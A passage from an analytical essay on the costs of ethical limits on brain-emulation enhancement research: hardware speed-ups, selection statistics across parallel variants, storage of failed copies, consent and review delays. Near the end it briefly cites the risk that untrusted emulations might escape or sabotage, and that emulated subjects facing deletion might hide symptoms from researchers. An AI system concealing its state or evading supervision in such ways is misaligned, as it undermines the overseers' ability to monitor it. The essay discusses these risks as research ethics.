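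The most recent result is less encouraging. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports running the benchmark on four specialised chips at a record 22.7 times natural speed. Doubling the hardware to eight chips reduced the speed to 15.6 times at best. The neurons in this model need very little arithmetic, so most of the work is looking up connections and passing signals. The chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and spreading the neurons over more chips makes each exchange slower.

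At 1,000 times human speed, a tenth of a millisecond of brain time takes 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels 30 metres. At a million times human speed, light travels only three centimetres in the equivalent interval. Hanson's estimate could still hold, because signals between distant parts of a real brain take much longer than a tenth of a millisecond, so only neighbouring neurons would need to exchange signals that often. But engineers would have to lay out the hardware somewhat like a brain, and they couldn't get the speed just by buying more chips.

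Data on energy use support Hanson better. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) cites figures for the same benchmark on two graphics processors. One ran it about twelve times faster than the other but used about 1.6 times as much energy per signal, so the energy needed for a given amount of brain activity rose much less than the speed.

Language models run into a similar limit. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time it takes N chips to produce one piece of text as

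time = 2a(√N − 1) + b ÷ N

where b is the time one chip would need to read the whole model from memory and a measures the delays in communication between chips. Adding chips shrinks the second term and increases the first. The time is shortest at N = (b ÷ a)^(2/3), and beyond that number more chips make the system slower. At the fastest setting, when it uses many chips, each piece of text costs about three times the minimum. Market prices show a larger premium but are a poor guide to costs. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported up to six times the price for 2.5 times the speed, and Anthropic later charged a third as much for fast mode on a newer model.

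It therefore seems reasonable to assume that the hardware needed rises in proportion to speed for modest speed-ups, but this is unproven for 1,000 times human speed. The running example doesn't need the assumption to hold that far. If the hardware needed rose with the 1.2th power of speed, ten variants with 1,000 units each would run at about 316 times human speed instead of 1,000, and the round would take 21 days instead of 20.3. If speed could not exceed 22.7 times human speed, the round would take 33 days. If the limit were 10 times, the constrained program could not use its spare hardware to run faster, and its rounds would take 50 days, the same as the unrestricted program's. The constrained program's rounds therefore take between 20 and 50 days before review.

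Very fast tests create problems besides hardware costs. At 1,000 times human speed, a 300-day test takes about seven hours, and nobody at human speed could hold a conversation with the variant. Researchers who wanted to know whether she still cared about her friends would need companions running as fast as she does, and these use hardware too. Monitoring is a more serious problem. If she became severely distressed while the only human monitor was away for an hour, she would experience six weeks of suffering. At 100 times human speed, she would experience about four days, and at 10 times, ten hours. A constrained program would need automatic alarms or monitors who are themselves fast emulations. Without them, it should probably accept the 50-day round.

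## Estimating what thousands of parallel variants add

Spare hardware can shorten the rounds of a small program, but a program with ten variants still tries only ten edits in each round. How much this slows it depends on how the effects of edits are distributed. If most edits have small effects that cluster around an average, the best of 1,000 is only about twice as good as the best of ten. If almost every edit is useless and one in several thousand works, 1,000 variants find a working edit in about a ninetieth of the rounds that ten would need. Nobody knows which description fits brains better, and the answer affects the slowdown factor far more than the length of a round does.

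### Many edits with small effects

Suppose that the true effects of edits follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the average edit neither helps nor harms. The standard deviation of the effects, or "spread" for short, measures how much they vary. A program puts one edit into each variant, tests every variant without error and keeps the best. The table gives the best edit's expected advantage over an average edit.

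| Variants per round | Expected best, in spreads | Compared with 10 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.6 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.5 times |

Going from 10 variants to 1,000 multiplies the number of people in the experiment by 100 but the gain per round by only 2.1. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, explains why the gain grows more slowly. The chance that the next random draw will be the best so far falls from roughly 1 in 10 after 10 draws to about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 draws, and a new best usually beats the old one by less.

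Animal and plant breeders use a formula that also covers imperfect tests:

gain per round = intensity × accuracy × spread

Intensity is the expected best from the table. Accuracy is the correlation between test scores and true effects, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. If the spread is one IQ point and the accuracy is 0.5, a program gains 1.6 points per round with 1,000 variants and 0.8 with ten. Accuracy and spread multiply both results equally, so the ratio of the gains stays at 2.1 as long as both programs' tests are equally accurate.

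The same arithmetic applies to human embryo selection. Doctors would fertilise several eggs from one couple, read each embryo's DNA and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom tabulated the expected gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they simulated ten million couples with a spread of 7.5 IQ points between siblings, and the best of ten embryos gained 11.5 points. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives rounded gains of 4 points for the best of two embryos, 12 for the best of ten and 19 for the best of 100.

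These figures are the expected best of N multiplied by 7.5. The same calculation gives about 24 points for the best of 1,000, so going from 100 embryos to 1,000 would add less than going from two to ten.

They also assume perfect prediction. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that a predictor using common genetic variants could explain about a third of the differences in intelligence scores, which would limit the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos to 9 points. With the best predictor available in 2016, the gain would have been about 3 points. For real IVF patients, the estimate falls to less than one point after allowing for embryos that fail to survive freezing, implant or come to term. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a more sceptical essay, estimates a gain of about 6 points from choosing the best of ten and finds that the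 gain soon levels off as the number of embryos rises.

Repeating selection helps much more than choosing from a larger pool. In iterated embryo selection, which nobody can yet do in humans, technicians would turn cells from the best embryos into new eggs and sperm, cross them, and select again. Bostrom puts the possible gain at over 100 IQ points. Ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, 100 embryos in all, would gain a total of 115 points if the spread among embryos never shrank. A single round of choosing the best of 1,000 would gain 24. The spread would shrink, though, as selection used up the variation among the donors. Researchers working on emulations wouldn't be limited to a fixed stock of variation because they could invent new edits, though they might run out of good ideas.

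### Rare edits that work

Now suppose instead that one edit in 5,000 works and the rest are useless. A program with N variants in a round finds at least one working edit with probability

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^N

and the average number of rounds it needs is one divided by that probability. With 1,000 variants the chance is about 18% per round, so the program needs 5.5 rounds on average. With ten variants the chance is 0.2%, and it needs about 500. The ratio is about 91. If every round takes 50 days, as in the running example, the larger program succeeds in about nine months on average and the smaller one in 68 years.

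The ratio isn't exactly 100 because the larger program sometimes finds two working edits in the same round, when one was enough. This waste grows as working edits become more common.

| Edits that work | Rounds with 1,000 variants | Rounds with 10 variants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 500 | 1.2 | 50 | 44 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5.5 | 500 | 91 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 99 |

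Anything that improves the odds before a test on a person, such as a good surrogate, would therefore help the small program most.

The moral effect of a cap on variants also depends on how rare working edits are. If they are rare, a program tests roughly 5,000 people before it finds one edit that works, with or without the cap. The cap spreads those tests over decades, which gives monitors time to stop a bad line of research, but it spares almost nobody if the program continues. If effects are bell-shaped, the cap spares nearly everyone. Ten rounds with 1,000 variants each use 10,000 people, while a program with ten variants per round achieves the same total gain with about 210.

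### When the average edit does harm

The effects of edits can follow a bell curve that isn't centred on zero. If Shulman is right that most edits impair the subject, the average edit is harmful. This makes the small program look worse, because its best variant is often no better than the unedited original. The comparison assumes both programs keep the original whenever no variant beats it.

| Average edit | Edits that help | Gain with 10 variants | Gain with 1,000 | Ratio |
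|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 1.54 | 3.24 | 2.1 |
| 1 spread of harm | 16% | 0.59 | 2.24 | 3.8 |
| 2 spreads of harm | 2.3% | 0.08 | 1.24 | 15 |
| 3 spreads of harm | 0.13% | 0.004 | 0.28 | 74 |

In the last row, helpful edits are so rare that the bell curve behaves almost like the search for rare edits. So 2.1 is a lower bound for programs that keep only the winner of each round, unless researchers can pick edits that help more often than not. The ratio is about 4 if "most" means five edits in six, and about 15 or a little more if it means 49 in 50.

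### Choosing between variants and speed

These results also show how an unrestricted program should divide its hardware. The next table uses the round lengths from the running example and assumes 10,000 hardware units, hardware use proportional to speed, perfect tests, and edits whose average effect is zero.

| Variants at once | Round, days | Gain per year, in spreads | Days to find a 1-in-5,000 edit |
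|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 320 | 4 | 370 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 24 | 276 |
| 100 | 23 | 40 | 1,160 |
| 10 | 20.3 | 28 | 10,200 |

If effects are bell-shaped, the program should run 100 variants at 100 times human speed. A program with ten variants at 1,000 times human speed would gain 28 spreads a year, more than one with 1,000 slower variants. The best unrestricted choice would gain 40, so the slowdown would be 40 ÷ 28, or about 1.4, not counting review. These yearly gains look enormous only because a spread is a small unit. If one spread were half an IQ point, 40 spreads would be 20 points, and even that gain would require a continuing supply of good edits.

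For rare edits, 1,000 variants is the best of the four choices, and the program with ten fast variants takes 37 times as long. Both comparisons assume that a mind can run at 1,000 times human speed and that its monitors can keep up. If no emulation can run faster than ten times human speed, the ratios return to 2.1 and 91.

### What theory proves about parallel search

Computer scientists have studied the same trade-off in abstract form. Lehre and Sudholt (2019), in *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds*, consider designs made of n on-off switches. A search method tests λ designs per round, and its only information about the problem is the scores from earlier rounds. It makes each new design by changing one earlier design, without favouring any particular switch or setting.

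Lehre and Sudholt prove that every such method almost certainly needs at least this many tests to find a chosen target:

the larger of cλn ÷ ln λ and (1 − δ) n ln n

Here ln is the natural logarithm (the formula counts ln λ as 1 when it would be smaller), c is a constant of at least 1/60, and δ can be as close to zero as one likes. Dividing by λ turns tests into rounds, and the minimum becomes the larger of

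cn ÷ ln λ and (1 − δ) n ln n ÷ λ

While λ is small, the right-hand term is larger, and doubling the number of variants might halve the number of rounds. Lehre and Sudholt call this a linear speed-up, meaning that the number of rounds falls in inverse proportion to λ while the total number of tests rises by at most a constant factor. Once λ is large, the left-hand term is larger, and the minimum number of rounds falls only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of λ. Going from 10 variants to 1,000 then cuts that minimum to a third.

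The cut-off between the two depends on the problem. In LeadingOnes, a standard test problem, the score is the number of correct switches before the first wrong one. Only one switch can raise the score at any moment, so useful changes are rare, and the speed-up stays linear until the number of variants (λ) is about the number of switches (n), or about 1,000 variants for 1,000 switches. In OneMax, the score counts every correct switch, so many different small changes help. The cut-off there comes much earlier, at about 20 variants for 1,000 switches, ignoring constants.

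The constants matter, however, because with c at its guaranteed minimum of 1/60, the logarithmic term for 1,000 switches doesn't dominate until λ passes 3,000. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that the 1,000th brain variant is a waste, though it establishes the shape of the curve for very large problems and supports the general pattern that parallel search helps most when useful changes are rare.

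Badkobeh, Lehre and Sudholt published an earlier version in 2014 that applied to any problem with a single best solution. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, a 2018 survey, gives that version's condition that λ not exceed e raised to the square root of n. The 2019 paper extends the result to problems with enormous numbers of good solutions and to getting close to one of them. An enhancement program might be able to stop long before that, because its goal is to make a person smarter rather than to find the best possible brain.

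A counting argument gives another limit. Suppose researchers learn only which of N variants won each round. A round then has N possible outcomes, and t rounds have N^t. To single out one design among a million, N^t must be at least a million, which requires at least six rounds with ten variants or two with 1,000. Again, the minimum falls with the logarithm of N. Blind search usually takes far longer than this minimum, as the 500 rounds for a rare edit show. The argument therefore limits what a large program can achieve, but a small one could still be much slower.

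Larger programs can also afford bolder edits. Bolder edits differ more in their effects, but they also do more harm on average. If the average harm grows with the square of the spread σ, the gain per round is

iσ − kσ²

where i is the intensity and k measures how quickly harm rises. The best spread is i ÷ 2k, which gives a gain of i² ÷ 4k. The gain now depends on the square of the intensity, so 1,000 variants gain 4.4 times as much as ten instead of 2.1 times. Evolution strategies, search methods that vary a design at random and keep the best offspring, show this pattern on simple problems when they tune the size of their steps. For large N, the square of the intensity grows roughly in line with the logarithm of N. Even with well-chosen boldness, then, each tenfold increase in variants adds a similar amount to the gain.

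### Keeping more than the winner

All of these figures except the one for finding a single rare edit assume that each round keeps only its best variant, which discards most of the helpful edits a large round finds. If the effects of 1,000 edits follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 500 of them help. If those effects add up, researchers could put all 500 edits into one emulation and gain about 400 spreads in one round. A program with ten variants would combine its five helpful edits and gain about 4. The large program would gain 100 times as much, even though no edit is rare.

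Lehre and Sudholt's bound doesn't rule this out, because it covers only methods that make each new design from one earlier design, not methods that combine results from several.

It seems very unlikely that anyone could safely combine 500 untried edits in one brain. Salamon's comparison with spaghetti code is a warning that edits which help separately may do damage together. But a program might manage to combine ten. The ten best of 1,000 edits have a total effect of about 26 spreads if they add up, against 4 for the small program's five, so the ratio would be between 6 and 7. How edits interact therefore matters as much as how often they help, and nobody has measured those interactions for any kind of brain edit.

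Interactions between edits could also favour the small program. If each improvement changes which further edits help, most of the other results from a large round become outdated once the researchers adopt the best variant. Shortening rounds would then help more than enlarging them.

### When the best score is mostly luck

A tested variant's score is its true effect plus an error. When researchers pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 variants, they tend to pick one with a large lucky error, so its score overstates the edit's effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

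Intelligence tests show how large the problem could be. The essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the average difference between one person's scores 30 days apart at 8 points. If the errors are bell-shaped, a single score has an error with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Suppose that the edits themselves have a spread of one point. The scores then have a standard deviation of

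√(7² + 1²) ≈ 7.1 points

and the best of 1,000 appears to have gained 3.24 × 7.1, or about 23 points. The accuracy of the test is 1 ÷ 7.1, or 0.14, so by the selection formula the expected true gain is 3.24 × 0.14 × 1, which is less than half a point. A team that reported the winning score would overstate the improvement about fifty times.

With ten variants, the apparent gain is 11 points and the true gain about 0.2. Both programs exaggerate the gain by the same factor, but the error in points is much larger for the bigger program. Researchers would also find it hard to give up a winning variant that seemed to have gained 23 points.

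The remedy is to test the edit again on fresh copies and ignore the score that won it the place. Luck on the first test doesn't carry over to the second. But a single retest has an error of 7 points too, and bringing the error down to one point takes 49 independent tests. The large program would therefore do better to try fewer edits and use several copies for each:

| How the program uses 1,000 variants | Expected true gain, in points |
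|---|---|
| 1,000 edits, 1 copy each | 0.5 |
| 100 edits, 10 copies each | 1.0 |
| 20 edits, 50 copies each | 1.3 |

A program with only ten variants gains about 0.23 points at best, by testing five edits on two copies each. The large program's advantage is now a factor of nearly six, not 2.1, because its extra copies let it measure each edit more accurately as well as choose from more edits. The small program could close some of this gap by measuring each person more accurately.

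False alarms are the equivalent problem in a search for rare edits. Suppose that one edit in 5,000 works, and that a test never misses it but passes 1% of useless edits. A round of 1,000 variants then produces, on average, about ten false alarms and 0.2 real successes, so only about 2% of the edits that pass really work. If those edits must pass again on fresh copies, false alarms fall to 0.1 per round, and about two thirds of the edits that pass both tests really work. A third test raises that share above 99%. These retests use few variants, but each adds 30 days in the running example if the researchers wait for the result.

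The small program also gets about 50 false alarms before its first real success, but over a longer period, because it tests the same number of edits more slowly.

### Which case brain edits resemble

Genetics gives the best evidence for small effects. Hundreds or thousands of genes contribute to intelligence, and their effects largely add up, which is why IQ scores form a bell curve. *Embryo editing* discusses a 2015 study in which the variant with the largest effect shifted scores by about 0.03 standard deviations, or half an IQ point. Larger studies have since replaced that one, but none has found a common variant with a large benefit. A spread of one point for single genetic edits is therefore generous.

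Bostrom adds that each person carries perhaps hundreds of mutations that slightly impair how cells work. Researchers would know in advance to replace these with the usual versions. If edits like these worked on an emulation, the average edit might well help, and mass testing would have only a small advantage.

These gene variants would probably work less well on an adult. Many of them probably act by shaping the brain as it grows, and an emulated adult's brain has already grown. Bostrom likewise expects that, in living people, changes to an embryo would achieve more than changes to a mature brain, which can only adjust an existing structure. Natural variation is also a biased sample of possible edits, because evolution has already removed most of the very harmful variants from the population. Arbitrary changes to a brain's software have not been filtered in this way.

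Evidence from drugs and surgery also suggests that edits to adult brains usually bring modest benefits and make something else worse. Stimulants help many healthy people stay alert and do somewhat better on some tasks, but no drug has turned an ordinary student into an outstanding one. Deep brain implants can dramatically restore movement in people with Parkinson's, but Bostrom describes a study in which patients with implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. He concludes that enhancing a healthy brain is probably much harder than treating a damaged one. This evidence fits a bell curve centred below zero, with a ratio nearer 4 or 15 than 2.1.

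The case for rare, large improvements rests mostly on changes that biology could not make. If a single mutation had made people much smarter without drawbacks, it would probably have spread long ago. But evolution had to keep the brain small enough for birth and able to run on scarce food. An emulation has neither limit, so adding neurons or connections might bring gains that no gene or drug can. Most such attempts would probably fail or do harm, since the rest of the brain developed without the additions and there are no natural examples to copy. For these edits, the ratio could be close to 91.

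How progress would continue after the early rounds is also uncertain. Yudkowsky describes an argument that the easy improvements run out quickly, so returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. He contrasts this with human evolution, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He calls the comparison incredibly oversimplified, and evolution acted on whole growing bodies, not finished brains. Still, it is some evidence that repeated selection can keep producing gains for a long time. But if good edits become scarcer with each round, a program could start with edits whose effects follow a bell curve and end up searching for rare good ones. A cap of ten variants would then delay the first modest gain in memory only slightly, but could greatly delay a large one.

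## Estimating the cost of consent, review and keeping failed copies

Under light limits, a program could run as many variants as before but would have to keep the failures. In the running example, each round of 1,000 variants produces one winner and 999 failures. Shulman called deletion essential because failures take up computing power, so his claim depends on how much hardware those 999 people need. The program could give them ordinary lives at human speed, run them very slowly, try to repair them, or pause and store them.

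Giving failed copies ordinary lives would use the most hardware. One round's failures would take 999 of the program's 10,000 hardware units, about 10%, and at that rate ten rounds would use nearly all of them. A sensible program would instead run only as many new variants as the remaining hardware allowed. It would lose about a tenth of its remaining capacity each round and be down to about 350 variants after ten. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the best of 350 is only about 10% lower than the best of 1,000, a tolerable loss. A search for rare edits would succeed about a third as often. At human speed, then, Shulman is roughly right about rare edits but exaggerates for common ones.

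A program with ten variants adds only nine units a round. If it runs the variants at 100 times human speed, it has 9,000 spare units, which would take 1,000 rounds, or 63 years, to fill.

Repair would add little time if removing the edit is enough. If researchers removed each failed edit and watched the person for 30 subjective days, they would need to run about 30,000 subjective days in total. The full hardware can do that in three calendar days, so the round would grow from 50 days to 53. But a brain that has spent 300 days adapting to an edit might react badly to losing it, much as people react badly to stopping some drugs. Restoring the person from a backup would avoid this but erase those 300 days. A successful repair also produces a healthy adult who may reasonably ask for a life at human speed.

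Some failed copies could not be cured. Sandberg raises this problem in a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*. If it is wrong to end the life of a brain-damaged human, it is also wrong to end the life of an emulation with the same damage, so a program could accumulate many "patients" who use resources and contribute nothing to the research.

| What happens to the failures | Cost per round with 1,000 variants | Cost per round with 10 variants |
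|---|---|---|
| Life at human speed | 999 units, permanently | 9 units, permanently |
| Life at a thousandth of human speed | About 1 unit, permanently | About 0.01 units, permanently |
| Edit removed, then 30 days of observation | All hardware for 3 days | All hardware for about 40 minutes |
| Paused and stored | About $160 million of disk space | About $1.4 million of disk space |

### The price of a stored person

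Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a fairly simple model of a human brain needs 8,000 terabytes. If disk space costs $20 a terabyte, close to what large hard drives have sold for in recent years, storing one person costs $160,000 and storing 999 costs about $160 million.

Storing failed copies would cost a lot of money but take up a small part of the budget. If a living professional charges $100 an hour, djbinder's figures imply that an emulation costs $4,000 to $20,000 an hour to run. A 300-day test would cost $29 million to $144 million per variant, and storing her afterwards would add between 0.1% and 0.6%. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of advanced AI might reasonably spend about 0.1% of their budget on storing their systems. The program would need a slightly larger share, and two or three times as much if it kept spare copies in different buildings.

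Disks also wear out. If they last five years, storage costs about $3.65 an hour per person, or less than a thousandth of the cost of running her. Overcoming Bias' *The Ghosts Of Em* puts the ratio much lower, at no more than a millionth, using figures that Katja Grace of AI Impacts compiled in 2015. The two calculations use different estimates of the brain's memory and the price of computing. Neither is very reliable, but both find that storing a person costs far less than running her.

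Storing a person should cost less than about 1% as much as running her, even if emulations became much cheaper to run. A running emulation has to hold the same data in fast memory, which costs more than a hundred times as much per terabyte as disk. A thousandfold saving of the kind Hanson predicted would cut the cost of running someone to $4 to $20 an hour, but a saving that large would have to shrink the data too, making storage cheaper as well. If the data didn't shrink, storing her could cost nearly as much as running her. Even at 1%, storing a round's 999 failures would take the equivalent of ten units, and it would take 1,000 rounds to fill the hardware.

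The program could save money by storing only the differences between a variant and her original. If a tenth of the brain's data changed during the test, the cost would fall to about $16,000 per variant. Nobody knows the fraction, and it could be much higher after 300 days because living brains constantly adjust their connections. Every stored variant would also depend on the original's file, so the program would want several copies of it.

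Bostrom and Shulman describe a fallback for AI systems that needs less storage, which is to save enough information to recompute the final state exactly. For an emulation, that means saving her starting state, the edit, the random numbers and everything she sensed. If her senses delivered 20 million bits a second, 300 days of input would fill about 65 terabytes, less than 1% of the full file. But recomputing her final state means running her through all 300 days again. If she suffered during the test, restoring her would make her suffer again, so this is a bad way to store the people who most need help.

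Deletion saves serious money only when an emulation has run for a short time. Storing one costs $160,000, which could be more than the cost of a one-day test ($96,000 to $480,000) and is far more than the cost of an hour of running ($4,000 to $20,000). This matters for replacing tired workers with rested copies, which Shulman thinks could multiply output severalfold on short tasks. A program that staffed its laboratory this way could not afford to keep every copy in full, although after one hour the differences from the original might be small enough to store cheaply.

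### Whether a paused person is dead

Cheap storage helps only if pausing someone is better than deleting her. Bostrom and Shulman compare survival as an emulation to waking from a coma, and they think a person can survive being moved from one computer to another. On this view, a pause does no harm in itself as long as someone later restarts her.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Shulman cites, held that what matters in survival is "Relation R", the chain of memories, intentions and character that connects a person now to a person later, rather than strict identity. A variant who restarts after a century has this relation to her earlier self as fully as one who restarts after a minute. But if nobody ever restarts her, no later person has it, and she has lost as much as if the program had deleted her. The value of a pause therefore depends on the chance that it ends. If that chance is 1%,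 storage is only slightly better than deletion, however safe the disks are. A program that took the rule seriously would set aside money for restarting people and specify who decides when to do it.

The blog post *Value of a Computational Process?* describes an emulated person who cuts off all contact with the world and enjoys being alone. It concludes that turning her off would be wrong, even if nobody would know the difference and the hardware has other uses. Pausing a contented variant to make room for the next round seems wrong for the same reason, unless she has agreed to it. Pausing someone in severe distress is much easier to defend.

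Running the failures slowly would reduce the computing needed to keep them, but only by giving them very little life. Hanson expects something similar in his society of emulations. According to Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016), copies that split off for menial tasks, which he calls "spurs", might work for only a few minutes and then have a long retirement at a slower speed. At a thousandth of human speed, a copy would experience less than nine hours per calendar year. If experience is proportional to computing speed, as Bostrom and Shulman believe, the 999 failures together would get about as much life each year as one person at human speed.

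In Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares slow emulations to ghosts, because they have little influence and react too slowly to make useful allies. They are also closer to death in their own time. If civilisation lasts another thousand years, an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed gets one more year. Much lower speeds are possible in theory. Grace's middle estimate for the slowest speed worth paying for is a ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. As AI Impacts puts it, "immortality looks a lot like dying". Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* asks whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can deal with the rest of society. If they do, slow retirement needs consent as much as pausing does. Its one advantage over pausing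 is that a slow emulation can still complain, though only after a long delay.

Philosophers also disagree about whether ending a short-lived copy is a death. If psychological similarity is what matters, deleting an emulation and starting a copy saved the night before might be no worse than forgetting a night out. Shulman credits this comparison to a 1994 essay by Hanson. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, describes short-lived copies called spurs, which end after a couple of subjective hours. Shulman adds that someone could regard deletion as a real death and still accept it, like a soldier who would die for her country, and do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

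Both arguments are weak for a variant at the end of a 300-day test. A night out is a poor comparison for most of a year, and the soldier's reasoning applies to her only if she still shares her original's projects, which the edit may have changed.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But one set of weights serves every conversation a model has, so the policy resembles keeping the unedited emulation and deleting all its variants. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer to store the final state of every instance that runs. Under any such promise, the storage may also last only as long as the institution that made it.

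### Getting consent from someone who can be copied

The light limits require consent, and at least three people could give it: the human whose brain the technicians scan, the emulation who agrees to become the template, and the variant who lives with the edit. They start with the same memories but face very different risks.

The person being scanned can agree to the scan and to the first run. If the scan destroys her brain, she can't be consulted later, so her instructions have to cover what happens if the emulation turns out badly. She has less authority over copies made years afterwards, because she won't be the one who lives their lives. The template emulation is better placed to consent to these copies because she is awake, can talk to researchers, and can expect to wake up as one of them. Hanson's idea that an emulation accepts the terms of a copy's life in advance applies well to her.

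Asking the template for consent takes little time. If she spends five minutes on each of 1,000 proposed edits, she needs 83 hours, or about eight long working days, which is less than one calendar day at ten times human speed. If her review adds a full day, the round takes 2% longer. Asking before copying also avoids making copies who then refuse their edits. If researchers made 1,000 copies first and 10% refused, the program would have 100 unedited people who had never agreed to anything and needed somewhere to live.

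Each copy should still have a chance to refuse after she wakes up, since she now knows which edit is hers. Giving each copy one subjective hour to decide would hardly slow the research. However, the copies will probably all reason alike, so 1,000 agreements are not 1,000 independent judgments that the experiment is safe. Nobody can tell a copy much about the effects of an untried edit, and if Shulman is right, most of the possible outcomes are bad. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making anyone who will probably be very unhappy, even if she would endorse the decision to make her.

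Withdrawal is harder to arrange. A volunteer in an ordinary drug trial can stop taking the pills and go home, but a variant can run only on hardware that somebody else controls. A real right to withdraw would let her keep the edit, remove it or pause, and would guarantee her enough hardware to live on. Bostrom and Shulman list the absence of any provision for release among the things that would make current AI training extremely unethical if anyone did it to humans.

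The research loses little when people withdraw. If a fifth of 1,000 variants withdraw at random and the program discards their results, the expected best score falls by about 2%, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With ten variants, it falls by 7 or 8%. A search for rare edits needs a quarter more rounds with either number of variants. But withdrawals wouldn't be random. People would withdraw mostly because the edit made them feel worse, and the program would have rejected many of those edits anyway.

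A variant with a damaged memory may not be able to weigh her choices. She might agree to continue, forget the conversation and agree again the next morning. An edit that made her more compliant would be worse, because her consent would mean very little even if she gave it clearly. Gizmodo quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists create with cognitive deficits in order to study them. He points out that such machines would have no representative on any ethics committee.

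An unedited copy of an emulation can represent her better than anyone can represent a human patient, because the copy shares all her memories up to the edit and knows what she wanted. Researchers need unedited copies as controls anyway. If each copy acted as guardian for 20 variants, 50 guardians running at ten times human speed would take 500 units, or 5% of the hardware. A guardian could use the veto that Bostrom and Shulman propose for earlier saved states.

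The veto works less well when an edit succeeds. If a variant becomes much better at reasoning and decides that one of her old beliefs was wrong, her guardian may see this as damage. Neither is a neutral judge, so it would be sensible to let the guardian pause the variant and call for an outside review, but not undo the edit alone.

### Subjects with a reason to hide symptoms

Defenders of consent can reply that it improves the research even though it slows it. If the unrestricted program deletes everyone who does poorly, every variant has a strong reason to hide bad symptoms and exaggerate good ones. A willing subject who knows that she will get treatment has a reason to say so if she stops missing her friends. Memory tests would not reveal such a change, and researchers don't yet know how to read it from a brain's activity.

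In the selection formula, the gain per round is proportional to the accuracy of the tests, so honest emulations could speed up the program. If concealment lowers the correlation between scores and true effects from 0.5 to 0.4, each round gains 20% less and the program needs 25% more rounds. Avoiding those extra rounds would offset most of the delay from a review that makes each round 1.3 times as long. However, the drop from 0.5 to 0.4 is an assumption, and no one has measured how honest an emulation would be in either situation.

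Unwilling subjects may also need guards. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, argues that humans would have to supervise untrusted emulations to prevent escape or sabotage, and that waiting for supervisors would reduce the emulations' speed advantage. He is discussing emulations that do research, but subjects held against their will would hardly be more trustworthy. If each of 1,000 variants needed an hour of human supervision, 20 supervisors working eight hours a day would take more than six days per round.

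But volunteers can mislead researchers too, because people who hope an enhancement works tend to see improvements. The unrestricted program could also ask for volunteers and treat them well, and Shulman's version of it already depends on copies who are willing to be sacrificed. Some of what the light limits require is therefore good practice that a competent rival would adopt anyway.

### Waiting for approval

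Ethics committees for human research usually take a few weeks to several months to approve a study, depending on how risky it is and whether the full committee has to meet. The running example assumes 15 days of review per round, which is quick for a study with serious risks. The next table adds different review times to the 50-day round.

| Review per round | Length of round | Compared with no review |
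|---|---|---|
| 1.5 days | 51.5 days | 1.03 |
| 15 days | 65 days | 1.3 |
| 60 days | 110 days | 2.2 |
| 120 days | 170 days | 3.4 |

Review slows a fast program most. Ten variants running at 100 times human speed finish a round in 23 days without review. Adding 15 days of review lengthens the round to 38 days, still shorter than the unrestricted program's 50 days. With 60 days of review, the round takes 83 days, and running the emulations faster would barely help.

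In a 2011 paper on ethics review in medicine, Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider proposed a way to estimate the harm from such delays. They multiply the number of lives a treatment will save per year by the time that review delays it. For a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year, a delay of 150 days, or ten rounds with 15 days of review each, would lead to about 4,100 deaths. The same calculation works for an enhancement if somebody can say what a year of having it is worth, which is much harder for a better memory than for a heart drug.

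A fair estimate would also subtract the harm that review prevents. If a committee stopped one bad round in which half of 1,000 variants would have suffered throughout a 300-day test, it would prevent 150,000 days of suffering, or about 410 years. A single medical experiment rarely puts so many people at risk, so the case for review is probably stronger for emulations than for most drug trials.

One review could cover several rounds. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, suggests that British rules for animal experiments could inspire rules for digital subjects. Under the British rules, each project needs a licence and a cost-benefit assessment, each researcher needs a personal licence, and each laboratory needs a licence and a review body. A project licence can cover many experiments. If one 60-day review covered ten rounds, it would add six days to each, and the slowdown factor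 would be 1.12 instead of 2.2. The committee would have to approve types of edit in advance, and any other edit would need a new application. This works well for small variations on a familiar edit, but a program searching for something nobody has tried would often have to reapply.

Reviewers could also be emulations. Running at ten times human speed, they could spend the same 15 subjective days on a proposal and return it in 1.5 days (first row of the table). Twelve of them would need 120 hardware units while they worked. This would save no time if the law also required a human committee to sign off at its usual pace.

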